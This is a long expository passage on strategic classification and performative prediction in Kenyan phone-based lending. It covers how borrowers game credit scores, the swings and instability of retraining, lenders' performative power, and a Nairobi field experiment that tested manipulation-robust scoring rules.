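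The one-feature example can show what this ignorance costs. Suppose that a share *a* of any change in the feature is real, so that raising the feature by *d* also raises the outcome by *ad*. The error becomes

(1 − *b*)² + *s*²*b*²(*b* − *a*)².

When *a* = 0, all change is gaming and the formula reduces to the earlier one. When *a* = 1, all change is improvement, and the naive weight of 1 has no error however much people differ. When *a* = ½ and *s*² = 1, the best weight is about 0.78. The lender therefore needs to know *a* to choose the weight, but it can't learn *a* from its old records, because nobody in them was changing the feature in response to a score. It could find out by giving some customers a reason to save and checking whether they repay better than similar customers without one.

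Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025) are more optimistic in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*. In their model, people can either manipulate or improve, and improving is harder but usually raises the feature further. A lender that expects gaming sets a stricter cutoff, which many people can't reach by manipulation alone, so some of them improve instead. The lender does this purely for profit, so the benefit to borrowers is a side effect.

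The results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Anyone in the model who chooses to improve is certain to become qualified, which is optimistic for a person trying to build a financial cushion on an irregular income. In phone lending, manipulation may also raise a feature's value more than improvement does. A savings group's treasurer can deposit the group's money in an afternoon, while saving the same amount herself could take a year. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh exclude the case where manipulation is both easier and more effective, because people would then choose it over improvement.

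### Who bears the cost

Designers who judge a scoring rule only by its accuracy ignore the effort and money people spend to satisfy it. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) define the social burden as the average effort and money that people who would repay must spend to qualify. They prove that if a lender makes its decisions more accurate by moving away from the rule that would be best without gaming, the social burden must rise.

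The paper then examines who would bear that burden, using 301,536 US credit scores on a scale from 0 to 100. A typical cutoff for the best loan rates was 58. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so a larger share of them would have to raise their scores to reach a given cutoff. Raising the cutoff widened the gap in burden between the groups.

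Raising the cutoff can widen the gap between two borrowers who would both repay. If one has a score of 50 and the other 60, a cutoff of 58 requires the first to gain 8 points and the second none. A cutoff of 68 requires gains of 18 and 8, so the difference grows from 8 points to 10. If each point also costs the first borrower more, the difference in their total costs is larger still. Milli and colleagues used real scores but assumed the cost of raising them, so their figures show how the burden would fall under that assumption, not what borrowers spent.

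Lenders also make wrong decisions when some applicants can raise their scores more easily than others. In the wallet example, if better-connected applicants can still add KSh 500 but poorer ones can add only KSh 200, a cutoff of KSh 1,500 is right for the better-connected group but shuts out poorer people who naturally keep between KSh 1,000 and KSh 1,300 and would have repaid. Lowering the cutoff to KSh 1,200 makes it right for the poorer group, but lets in better-connected people who naturally keep as little as KSh 700 and won't repay. Any cutoff in between leads to both kinds of error.

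Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2019), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, show that this pattern is general when one group faces higher costs. The decision-maker wrongly accepts some of the advantaged group and wrongly rejects some of the disadvantaged one. They also find cases in which subsidizing the people with higher costs leaves both groups worse off and benefits only the decision-maker.

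Reducing the weight on a feature harms borrowers less than raising a cutoff. In the one-feature example with a weight of 1, a person with *g* = 3 scores 1 point higher than they should, and a person with *g* = 1 scores 1 point lower. At a weight of 0.59, these errors shrink to about 0.35, and everyone spends less on manipulation. But people with good natural features also benefit less from them, so a borrower with *x* = 2 and average gaming ability scores only 1.18.

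### When people don't know the rule

Models of strategic classification usually assume a published rule, but Kenyan phone lenders don't publish theirs. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy is a lasting defense, because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from decisions, as the fraudster with 30 SIM cards did. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favors insiders who know how the system works.

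Secrecy can also hurt the lender. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) examines a designer who hides the rule but chooses it as if people could see it, and warns that this can be misleading. In the wallet example, the lender raised its cutoff to KSh 1,500 because it expected good borrowers to top up their balances. If it keeps the cutoff secret and these borrowers believe it is still KSh 1,000, those with balances between the two amounts won't top up, and the lender will reject them even though they would have repaid.

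Ball considers it unclear whether keeping the rule secret makes scores more accurate. Secrecy helps if it makes everyone less inclined to game. But if people form different beliefs about the rule, their responses will vary more, and that variation reduces accuracy. Suppose everyone in the one-feature example has the same manipulation cost, *c* = 1. Half of them think the feature doesn't count and leave it unchanged, while the other half think it counts twice as much as it does and raise it by 2*b*. The resulting error is (1 − *b*)² + *b*⁴, the same as when people knew the rule and differed in ability with *s*² = 1. The MicroSave interviews suggest that borrowers' beliefs do vary, since some had learned from promotions and others from friends.

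Milli and colleagues concede that people probably don't respond optimally even to a rule they know, and expect them to learn gradually. They mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to swap advice on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. A lender could start with an ordinary cutoff and raise it slowly, instead of imposing the full increase on borrowers who haven't yet started to game the score. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) allows for people who misunderstand either the rule or how one feature affects another. Such a person might put effort into something that neither raises their score nor helps them repay.

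Studies of human subjects support the broad idea that people adapt, but not the precise response *b*/*c*. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh cite Goergen and colleagues (2025), who found that candidates present themselves as more analytical when they know an algorithm will assess them, presumably because they are guessing at what algorithms reward. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh also cite studies of Uber drivers who coordinated to trigger higher fares. A model of people acting alone leaves out this kind of coordination.

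*How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) compares the standard model with advice from large language models on how to divide effort among features. The comparison can't show what people would do unaided, though it becomes more relevant as borrowers start asking chatbots how to raise their credit limits. If many borrowers get the same advice, their beliefs about the score may become more alike, but the advice will still be much easier for some borrowers to follow than for others.

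To use any of these models, a lender needs an estimate of manipulation costs, which researchers later tried to obtain in a field experiment in Nairobi. Ordinary lending records don't supply one. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024) explains that the designer sees how people respond to the current rule, but not how the same people would have responded to a different one. To find out, a lender has to change the rule and observe how its borrowers respond.

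## What happens when a lender retrains on borrowers who have adapted

Lenders already refit their scores to newer loans fairly often, when the old scores stop working. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, call secrecy combined with occasional retraining the "industry approach". They object that those who use it learn about manipulation from their mistaken decisions, which for a lender are unpaid loans. A less obvious problem with retraining is that the newer loans went to people who were responding to the old score, and they will respond differently to the next one.

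### Data that depend on the model

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues set out the framework that most later work uses. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the data it is meant to predict. If *θ* stands for a model's parameters, such as the weights in a credit score, then *D*(*θ*) is the distribution of features and outcomes that the lender sees once that model is in use. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the distribution *D* is the same whatever the model.

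The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data it produces:

PR(*θ*) = average of ℓ(*Z*; *θ*) for *Z* from *D*(*θ*).

Here *Z* is one person's features and outcome, and ℓ is the loss, for example the squared error of the prediction. The parameters appear twice because changing the model changes both its predictions and the people it makes predictions about.

A model is stable if no other model does better on the data that result from its use, so a lender that retrains on those data gets the same model back. A model is optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which measures how each model does on the data its own use would produce. When gaming is the only effect, the optimal model is the strategy-robust rule.

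A lender can check for stability by retraining and seeing whether the model changes. Checking for optimality is much harder because it requires knowing how people would have responded to all the models the lender didn't use (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*).

### Retraining in the one-feature example

In the one-feature example, the lender sees *x* + *bg*, a person's natural feature plus whatever they add in response to the weight *b*. To refit the score, it divides the covariance of this feature with the outcome by the feature's variance. The covariance is 1, since gaming ability is unrelated to the outcome, and the variance is 1 + *s*²*b*². Retraining therefore replaces *b* with

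1/(1 + *s*²*b*²).

When a feature has a high weight, borrowers game it a lot, so retraining on the next batch of data gives it a low weight. Borrowers then game the feature less, the data are less distorted, and the next retraining raises the weight again. The table starts from the naive weight of 1 and shows the error after borrowers respond.

| Version of the score | Weight, *s*² = 1 | Error in use | Weight, *s*² = 8 | Error in use |
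|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 5.50 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.88 | 4.79 |
| Long run | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.85 and 0.15 in turn | 4.27 and 0.73 in turn |

When *s*² = 1, the swings shrink and the weight settles near 0.68, where the error is about 0.32. This is slightly worse than the error of 0.29 at the optimal weight of 0.59. The fourth version of the score happens to come very close to the optimum, but retraining then moves it away again.

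The lender's own data give it a reason to do this. If it uses exactly the optimal weight and then retrains on fresh data, it will get a new weight of 0.74 and an estimate that the error will fall to 0.26. Once borrowers respond to the new weight, the error will instead rise to 0.37.

Near the stable weight *b*, each round of retraining overshoots to the other side and multiplies the remaining gap by 2(1 − *b*). The gap shrinks only if *b* is more than ½, which means that *s*² must be below 4. With *s*² = 8, the weight ends up alternating between about 0.85 and 0.15, with errors of about 4.3 and 0.73. The best fixed weight, about 0.34, has an error of 0.54. Ignoring the feature would give an error of 1, so the score is far worse than no score whenever the weight is 0.85. Yet each time the lender is about to introduce that weight, it estimates from its data an error of only 0.15.

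Higher loan limits alone could cause these swings, since making a loan 2.8 times as valuable to everyone has the same effect as raising *s*² from 1 to about 8. A lender could therefore retrain without trouble while its loans are small and then see swings as it raises its limits, even if its borrowers are no better at gaming the score than before.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

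*εβ*/*γ* < 1.

The constant *ε* describes how sensitive the data are to the model. If the lender changes the model's parameters by some distance, the distribution of people's data can move by at most *ε* times that distance. The size of this movement is the smallest average change in individual data that would turn the old distribution into the new one.

The constant *β* describes how smooth the loss is. Training follows the slope of the loss, and a small change in the data or the model changes that slope by at most *β* times as much. The constant *γ* describes how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. When *γ* is high, any set of data has a clear best model, so slightly different data lead to only a slightly different model.

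Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. With *ε* = 0.2, *β* = 2 and *γ* = 1, for example, this factor is 0.4, so at most about 1 percent of the original distance remains after five rounds.

If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the need for curvature with a loss that is a straight line, which is always lowest at one end of the allowed range. A tiny change in the data can tilt the line the other way and move the model to the opposite end, so it jumps back and forth forever, however weakly people respond. Retraining can also fail to settle if the loss isn't smooth, or if *ε* is as large as *γ*/*β*.

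If people respond abruptly, there may be no stable model. For example, a lender might phone a group of borrowers whenever it predicts at least a 50 percent chance of default, and they all repay if it calls and default if it doesn't. After predicting default and seeing everyone repay, the lender retrains and predicts repayment. It stops calling, everyone defaults, and the next model predicts default again. The optimal model predicts exactly 50 percent every time, although that prediction is always off by 50 percentage points.

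The theorem gives a guarantee for the worst case, so retraining can still work when the condition fails. In the one-feature example, if everyone games the feature heavily but equally well, *ε* is large, yet retraining still finds the right weight. This is because *ε* doesn't distinguish a shift shared by all borrowers, which is harmless in this example, from an unequal one.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most 2*Lε*/*γ*, where *L* is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in a person's data. If people respond weakly, a lender that has reached a stable model therefore has little left to gain. If they respond strongly, the limit is too loose to guarantee this, and Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal. They give conditions under which a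 lender can search for the optimal model directly. A well-behaved loss isn't enough, because people's responses can still give the performative risk a shape that leads the search to the wrong model.

### A simulation with large swings

A later version of Björkegren and colleagues' paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), simulates retraining with three features and 10,000 people. The first feature is by far the best predictor and also the easiest to manipulate. A randomly chosen half of the people can manipulate all the features ten times as easily as the other half. The designer knows this but not who is in which half.

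An ordinary regression has a squared error of 0.25 on unmanipulated training data, but about 4,198 in use, when people manipulate the first feature. Retraining on the manipulated data moves almost all the weight from that feature to the other two. People then manipulate those instead, and the error is about 1,491. Because the data on the first feature is now clean, the next regression puts weight on it again and has an error of about 4,215. After a thousand rounds the rule is still alternating, with errors of about 8,401 and 1,101.

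The strategy-robust rule gives the first two features small weights and almost ignores the third. Its error on the training data is 7.27, almost thirty times that of the ordinary regression. That gap does not last once people respond, and the strategy-robust rule has an error of 6.86 in use.

These numbers are weak evidence of how badly a real credit score would fail, because Björkegren and colleagues chose the parameters to illustrate a case in which manipulation has a large effect. Under the first regression, people raise the best feature by about 3 or 30 times its natural standard deviation, depending on how easily they can manipulate it. Borrowers seem unlikely to change their phone use that much for a small loan. Under these parameters, predicting the average for everyone would give an error of about 10. The strategy-robust rule avoids severe failure, but it recovers only about 30 percent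 of what there is to predict.

Retraining on all past data works much better in this simulation than retraining on only the latest batch. The paper's 2026 online appendix reports errors of 4,198 and 1,491 for the first two versions, as before, then 10.1 and 8.6, and eventually a steady 7.19. Keeping old data reduces the swings because the regression is also fitted to what people did under earlier rules. In the one-feature example with *s*² = 8, the same approach would bring the weight to its stable value of about 0.42, with an error of 0.58 compared with the optimal 0.54. A lender that keeps its old data can therefore get most of the benefit of anticipating the response, but only after using the bad early versions.

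The appendix also has a case in which manipulation helps. If the people the designer wants to select find manipulation easier, an ordinary regression's error falls from 24.6 in training to 20.5 in use, because manipulation then helps identify them. A strategy-robust rule that accounts for this lowers the error to 10.4. If the desired people find manipulation harder, the ordinary regression's error rises to 80.1 and the strategy-robust rule's to 29.5. A lender that retrains needs to know which case it is in, but the data from before the launch look equally good in both.

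All these calculations assume that everyone finishes adapting before the lender retrains. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that loan applicants may take years to work out how to respond. Long before borrowers have learned what the latest score rewards, a Kenyan lender can see whether they repaid a thirty-day loan. If only some borrowers respond to each version of the score, the data change more gradually and the swings may die out. But a new score can also look successful for months only because few borrowers have figured it out, and the lender may raise its loan limits because of those results.

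### When the loan itself changes who repays

The framework also covers feedback, such as a high interest rate that itself makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin can show how retraining handles it. Suppose there are two equally large groups of borrowers, and on standard terms 70 percent of the riskier group and 30 percent of the safer group would default. The lender charges more to people it rates as risky and less to people it rates as safe. For every 10 percentage points that the predicted default rate is above 50 percent, the higher price raises the actual rate by 2 points. For every 10 points it is below 50 percent, the discount lowers the actual rate by 2 points.

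The first score predicts that 70 percent of the riskier group will default. The lender prices the loans accordingly, and 74 percent default. The retrained score predicts 74 percent, and 74.8 percent default. With further retraining, the prediction converges on 75 percent, which matches the actual default rate. An auditor who compared predictions with outcomes would find nothing wrong, although 5 percentage points of the group's default rate come from the price of the loans.

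The optimal model in this example, meaning the one with the lowest prediction error, predicts that 83 percent of the riskier group will default, but only 77 percent then do. Overstating the risk reduces the error because the extreme prices push both groups' default rates closer to 0 or 100 percent, which makes outcomes easier to predict. The average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model. A lender that used the optimal model would make its riskier customers default more often in order to score them slightly more accurately.

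Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a lender might deal with the effect of interest rates on default by predicting default at a given rate, and they consider borrowers' strategic changes harder to fix. Even the easier fix requires data on similar borrowers who paid different rates. If a single score has set every rate, people with the same features have all paid the same rate, and the lender can't use their records to separate the effect of the rate from the risk they already posed.

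A low loan limit can make default more or less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes self-fulfilling predictions from those that prevent what they predict, as when a hospital identifies a patient who is likely to be readmitted and gives them extra care. A limit of KSh 500 may prevent a default in the same way, because almost anyone can repay that much. If the lender then retrains on these repayments without accounting for the size of the loans, it may conclude that similar people would be safe with KSh 10,000. But a trader who needs KSh 5,000 and gets KSh 500 may borrow the rest elsewhere at a high price and default on both loans, which would seem to justify the low limit.

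Loan terms also affect who borrows. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) simulates a lending market in which higher rates put off low-risk borrowers more than high-risk ones. When the lender raises its rates, its remaining customers are riskier on average, even though nobody has manipulated a feature or become more likely to default. The lender then trains its next model on these customers and may treat their higher average risk as a reason to raise rates again.

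### Applicants who leave no repayment record

In practice, lenders see repayment only for the applicants they accept, whereas the discussion so far has assumed they see it for everyone. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on accepted borrowers can go wrong even if nobody adapts to the score.

In their example, every applicant would repay. One in ten has a feature of 1 and the rest have −1. The score is the feature times a weight that can't be negative, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 0. With full information, it would choose a weight of 0 and approve everyone. If it starts with any positive weight, it lends only to the tenth with a feature of 1, sees them all repay, and raises the weight as far as it can. It never learns that the others would repay too. The example is deliberately extreme, since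 this model can't represent a high repayment rate that applies to everyone, but it shows how a perfect record among accepted borrowers can reinforce a mistaken rule.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose estimating a range of plausible repayment rates for rejected applicants and training for the worst case within it. The range comes from accepted applicants with similar features, and it narrows as successive models accept different kinds of people. They tested this in a simulated loan market based on FICO data, with 100,000 applicants per round and 400 rounds of retraining. The method performed almost as well as a lender that could see every outcome. Training on accepted borrowers alone produced a model further from the stable one, and a method that reused data from earlier rounds did no better. Reusing old data can reduce the swings caused by gaming, but the data still lack repayment outcomes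 for the kinds of applicants every earlier model rejected.

To build its range, the lender has to know how sharply repayment can differ between similar people. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that a lender with a strict cutoff can't learn this from its records of accepted borrowers, and in one test they estimate it by accepting a few applicants at random. Kenyan lenders gather similar information by making small first loans, but only about small amounts.

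### How much power a lender has over its borrowers

Whether any of this matters to a particular lender depends on how much the lender can change what people do. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) propose a measure of this in *Performative Power*. For each action a firm could take, such as introducing a new score, they average how far it would move each person's data. The firm's performative power is the largest of these averages. In the one-feature example, if *g* averages 2 and the lender can choose any weight from 0 to 1, a weight of 1 has the largest effect. Introducing it moves the average feature by 2 units, so the lender's performative power at launch is 2.

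A firm can reduce prediction error by learning, which means fitting its model better to the people it has, or by steering, which means pushing people toward behavior that is easier to predict. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner prove that performative power limits how much a firm can gain from steering, so a firm with little power can do hardly better than by training on current data.

In their theoretical market, a monopolist can have a lot of power because people will spend up to the full value of the service to meet the monopolist's requirements. Competition and outside options reduce this power. If two firms offer exactly the same service, their power can fall to zero, much as competition between two shops selling identical goods can eliminate their profits.

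By this reasoning, Safaricom and its partner banks, which held most of the Kenyan market around 2019, have more power than a small loan app over how people use their phones and accounts. But a small app with little power can still receive heavily gamed data. If a dozen lenders all reward a busy mobile-money account, borrowers will keep their accounts busy, and no single lender can change that by altering its own score. Ordinary retraining may be close to the best response for the small app, even if the resulting score is poor.

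When several lenders retrain at once, they can also disrupt one another. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe models in which each lender's data depend on every lender's score. Retraining still converges under conditions like those in the theorem for one lender, but other researchers have found conditions under which the scores move chaotically.

A review by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), suggests using performative power both to assess in advance whether a firm could cause a change and to measure the effect of something it has already done. Their method for measuring it uses the order in which digital platforms display content. A regulator studying lenders would need a different method, such as comparing customers just before and after a lender changes its score.

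### How much evidence comes from real lending

Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has deployed a series of models and recorded the distribution each one produced. Such a study would be slow and expensive, and possibly unethical, since some people would receive worse decisions for the sake of the data. Researchers have some real data on cases where a prediction changes only the outcome, such as schools helping pupils they expect to drop out. For credit, they usually take a dataset of real applicants and add a formula for how those people would respond.

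Perdomo and colleagues did this with a credit dataset from Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions. The incomes and numbers of credit lines were real, but the simulated borrowers changed their features according to a formula much like the one in the one-feature example. Many later papers have done the same.

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) uses Kaggle credit data to study prediction ranges that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. Ranges based on data from before borrowers responded contain the true value much less often as simulated manipulation grows. Retraining that accounts for the response restores the 90 percent rate but makes the ranges considerably wider. A lender could conclude that it should allow for more uncertainty about borrowers once they have adapted, which would probably mean smaller loans.

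*PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) applies a simulated shift to the same Kaggle data. When the shift is small, ordinary training does about as well as a method that accounts for it, but it falls further behind as the shift grows. This fits the argument that a lender with little power has little to gain from anything more complicated than ordinary training.

*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) adds changes that the lender didn't cause, again with simulated responses to credit data. This is more realistic for phone lending, where Björkegren and Grissen found that models lost accuracy over time even when nobody was gaming them. If the economy or people's phone habits keep changing, the stable model changes too, and a lender may never catch up with it.

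These experiments can show whether a method works when its assumptions hold, and sometimes when they are slightly wrong. They don't measure how strongly real borrowers respond, because the researchers chose the size of the response. The same is true of the simulated lending markets in *Statistical Inference under Performativity* and in the work of Valdrighi and colleagues. Björkegren and colleagues measured the response by paying people in Nairobi according to how they used their phones and telling some of them the rule, although the payments were rewards, not loans.

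## A field experiment in Nairobi with rules that people could game

Björkegren and colleagues ran their experiment in 2019 and early 2020 with the Busara Center, a behavioral research organization in Nairobi. As far as they know, nobody had previously used a strategy-robust rule on real people and measured how well it worked. EconPapers lists the article, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, in the ninth issue of the *American Economic Review* for 2026.

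Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that collected data like a digital lender's app but paid out rewards. It ran in the background and recorded more than 1,000 features of how people used their phones, including their calls, texts, apps, battery levels, wifi connections and movements. The researchers expected about 1,200 participants when they filed their plan with the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments. A larger budget let them recruit more, and 1,557 people took part. All were adults who owned a smartphone and could travel to Busara's offices.

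### Three kinds of week

Every Wednesday the app offered each participant a new challenge, which they had to accept before seeing it, so they couldn't take part only when they drew an easy one. They had until the following Tuesday to use their phones in whatever way they thought would pay best, and the money arrived by M-Pesa-style mobile transfer the next day.

In a control week, the app paid participants a flat amount however they used their phones, and so recorded their natural behavior. Every participant began with a control week, and during the first stage of the experiment about a third were randomly assigned another in any given week.

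In a single-behavior week, the app paid each participant for one behavior, with both the behavior and the rate chosen at random. One participant might earn KSh 12 for each incoming call, and another KSh 3 for each text sent in the evening. Some challenges deducted money for a behavior instead. Because the assignment was random, the researchers could attribute differences in phone use to the payments.

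The last eight weeks tested full rules. One challenge offered people up to KSh 1,000 (about $10 at the time) if the app predicted from their phone use that they were high earners. The formula used at most three features, and a higher predicted income brought a higher payment. Other challenges rewarded people for looking intelligent (defined as scoring above the median on a test of nonverbal reasoning), married, skilled with technology or socially active.

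The researchers randomly varied the type of rule in these challenges and whether participants saw its formula. Some participants faced a standard rule and others a strategy-robust one. Some saw only the target and the maximum reward, while others also saw the formula in words and a calculator with sliders that showed what different behavior would earn. One disclosed formula paid KSh 200, plus KSh 5 for every ten calls made, minus KSh 1 for every ten texts sent and another KSh 1 for every ten texts sent or received in the evening. The researchers rounded the weights because people in focus groups had trouble with decimals. Participants who had seen the formula for a target were never later given a challenge for that target with the formula hidden.

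### What it costs to change phone behavior

In the single-behavior weeks, people responded to the payments, but they changed some behaviors much more than others. Each extra US cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, 49 times the effect of paying for the number of people called during working hours. The estimate for texts is rough, with a standard error of 16, but the evidence that people responded to the payments overall is strong. Paying for missed incoming calls also led people to send more texts, perhaps to ask their friends to call.

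People reacted less to deductions than to payments, but doubling a payment roughly doubled the response, as the formula *b*/*c* in the one-feature example implies. Björkegren and colleagues could therefore estimate a cost *c* for each behavior from how much people changed it. Under the same model, changing a weekly total by *d* costs a person *cd*²/2, which gives the last column of the table.

| Behavior | Estimated *c* | Cost of ten more a week |
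|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | KSh 2 |
| Text received | 0.037 | KSh 2 |
| Call made | 0.48 | KSh 24 |
| Call received | 1.11 | KSh 56 |
| Different person who texts the participant | 6.04 | KSh 302 |

The order makes sense because texts are cheap, calls take more airtime and time, and a person who wants more incoming calls has to get other people to call. Patterns are even harder to change. The estimated *c* is about 92 for day-to-day variation in a person's texting and about 3.1 million for the average length of their calls in seconds.

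These figures are a better guide to which features people changed than to what changing them would cost a determined borrower. Taken literally, the last one would mean that lengthening one's average call by a single second costs about KSh 1.6 million. The researchers inferred costs from people's responses, so the estimate for a behavior is high if people couldn't change it, didn't understand the challenge, or didn't bother. Their method also pushes weak or noisy responses toward zero, which raises the estimated cost. The highest estimate was for the share of time people spent within half a kilometer of the Busara office, even though they could have raised that share by spending a free afternoon there. The features are also measured in different units, so the cost of an extra second of average call length isn't comparable to the cost of one more text.

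People also differed in how easily they could change their behavior. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Participants who described their technical skills as advanced found it only 9 percent easier on average, so most of the variation came from something the researchers couldn't observe.

In Ball's model, a feature that is hard for most people to fake but easy for a few can badly damage a score. The Nairobi data show little sign of such features. The easier a behavior was to change on average, the more that ease varied between people, almost in proportion, and behaviors that were hard to change were hard for nearly everyone. For phone data like these, the common advice to prefer features that are hard to fake therefore seems sound.

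Ignoring easily changed features has a drawback, because some of them carry useful information. A phone's average battery level, for example, was among the better predictors of income and intelligence, but people can raise it by charging their phones more. Björkegren and colleagues estimated how hard each feature was to change, and used those estimates to simulate a rule that ignored the easiest half. For income, this rule captured nearly all of the predicted gain from the strategy-robust rule once people knew the formula. For intelligence, it did slightly worse than making no adjustment for gaming.

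They also asked 171 people, mostly online survey workers in the US, to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments for different behaviors. The costs implied by these guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulation, a rule built on the guesses still achieved about 80 percent of the predicted improvement for income, but none for intelligence. Informed guesses might therefore give a lender some protection before it pays for an experiment, but the lender couldn't rely on them. One survey worker said that if the app paid enough per second of talking, they would call a friend and leave the line open all day, a trick that a cost estimate can easily miss.

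### From costs to a rule

The standard rules in the experiment came from LASSO, a common form of regression that penalizes large weights and drops features that add little. The researchers set the penalty so that at most three features remained, partly because the formula had to fit on the small screen of a cheap phone. LASSO selects features by how well they predict the target in the control weeks and does not account for how easily people could change them.

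The strategy-robust rules used the same control-week data, plus the estimated costs. For each set of weights it tried, the computer predicted how each person would respond and measured the error on that predicted behavior. The data didn't show who was good at gaming, so the computer drew ten possible levels of ability for each person from the estimated distribution and averaged over them. It then kept the weights with the lowest error.

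The two versions of the income rule were as follows, in shillings.

| | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 301 | 305 |
| Each call made | +0.63 | +0.54 |
| Each text sent | −0.40 | −0.11 |
| Each text received | +0.07 | 0 |
| Each text sent or received from 6 to 10 p.m. | 0 | −0.12 |

People with higher incomes tended to make more calls and send fewer texts. But anyone can send fewer texts without earning more, for example by switching to WhatsApp. The strategy-robust rule therefore cuts the weight on texts sent by almost three quarters and drops texts received. It adds evening texts, which people found somewhat harder to change, and keeps most of the weight on calls.

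The estimated costs imply that a typical participant who knew the standard rule would send about 11 fewer texts a week and make one more call, for an extra KSh 5. Under the strategy-robust rule, the same person would gain about KSh 1. If everyone gained this little, gaming would hardly matter, because payments under either rule already missed the right amount by about $3.60. The model predicts that disclosing the standard rule would do more harm than this, presumably because it allows for a few people who can game far more than average. When the researchers removed the unexplained differences in people's ability to game, the model predicted how disclosed rules would perform about as poorly as a model in which nobody games.

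### What people did when they faced the rules

People who knew the formula mostly changed their behavior in the way it rewarded. Across all the full rules, 75.4 percent of the estimated responses went in the rewarded direction when the formula was public, compared with 38.5 percent when it was hidden. Most of these estimates were too noisy to be statistically significant on their own, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any one of them.

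If people guessed at random, about half of the responses should go in the right direction, so 38.5 percent is oddly low. In the income challenge, people who couldn't see the formula made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, the reverse of what the formula rewarded, though neither change was significant. They may have been wrong about how people with high incomes use their phones. Phone habits may also have changed for other reasons, since the full rules ran from November to January and many of the control weeks came earlier.

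To judge the rules, Björkegren and colleagues compared what each person earned from their phone use with what they should have received given their actual income, intelligence or other trait. The table gives the typical size of the gap (the root mean squared error), averaged over all the targets. The last row gives the error that their model of gaming predicted for disclosed rules.

| | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
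|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, with no reason to game | $3.66 | $3.73 |
| Hidden rule | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Disclosed rule | $4.64 | $4.13 |
| Disclosed rule, as predicted by the model | $7.81 | $4.03 |

The strategy-robust rules were off by $0.51 less than the standard ones when the formula was public, an 11 percent improvement that is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.021). The difference was only $0.07 when the formula was hidden, which could easily be noise. The income challenge alone has too few observations to support a conclusion. With the formula public, its errors were $3.68 for the standard rule and $3.48 for the strategy-robust one, based on 90 and 74 weekly observations.

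Disclosing the standard rules raised their error by 23 percent from a baseline of $3.78. Error rose by 9.3 percent from the same baseline when the strategy-robust rules were disclosed instead. Switching to the robust rules therefore avoided a little over half of the increase in error, though with a wide margin of uncertainty.

The model greatly overestimated how much disclosure would increase the standard rules' error. It predicted a rise of more than $4 relative to the control weeks, but the actual rise was about $1. The researchers also calculated the $7.81 figure afterward, using their final cost estimates. Their preliminary estimates, made during the experiment, gave $5.83, which was closer to the actual result but still too high. For the strategy-robust rules, the final prediction was only $0.10 too low.

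The model was fairly good at ranking the disclosed rules by how badly they would do, which made it useful for choosing a rule. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that it works by helping the designer avoid rules that people would game heavily. That is encouraging for a lender that can't measure precisely how hard it is for borrowers to game a rule. But the model overestimated the damage from gaming, so a lender that used it to decide how much to spend on prevention would have spent far too much.

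The results also don't show that the adjusted rules identified people accurately. In the control weeks, phone data explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income and in intelligence. A rule that weak reduces the error by 1 to 2 percent compared with paying everybody the same amount, and disclosing the rule could easily erase that gain. Some other targets were easier to predict because they were themselves measures of phone use. Still, unless the rules explained more than about a fifth of the variation in the targets taken together, a flat payment would have had a lower error than even the disclosed strategy-robust rules.

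### How far the results apply to loans

In the experiment, nothing people did with their phones could change what the rules were meant to predict. Making more calls doesn't raise someone's income that week, for example, so every response to the rules was gaming. In lending, some of the things people do to raise their scores also make them more likely to repay, so the 23 percent could overstate the loss from disclosing a score based on such behavior. A loan can also affect whether the borrower repays it, while the experiment's rewards didn't affect what was being predicted.

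People might game a credit score for a real loan either more or less than they gamed the rules for these rewards. The average weekly payout was close to the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, about $4.80. Participants kept the money, whereas a borrower must repay a loan with a charge, so a reward of KSh 500 is worth much more than a loan of KSh 500. But payments stayed between KSh 50 and KSh 1,000 whatever people did, and near the middle of that range ten extra calls might earn KSh 5. A trader who needs the money today has more at stake, as does a borrower who believes that a good score will lead to years of rising limits.

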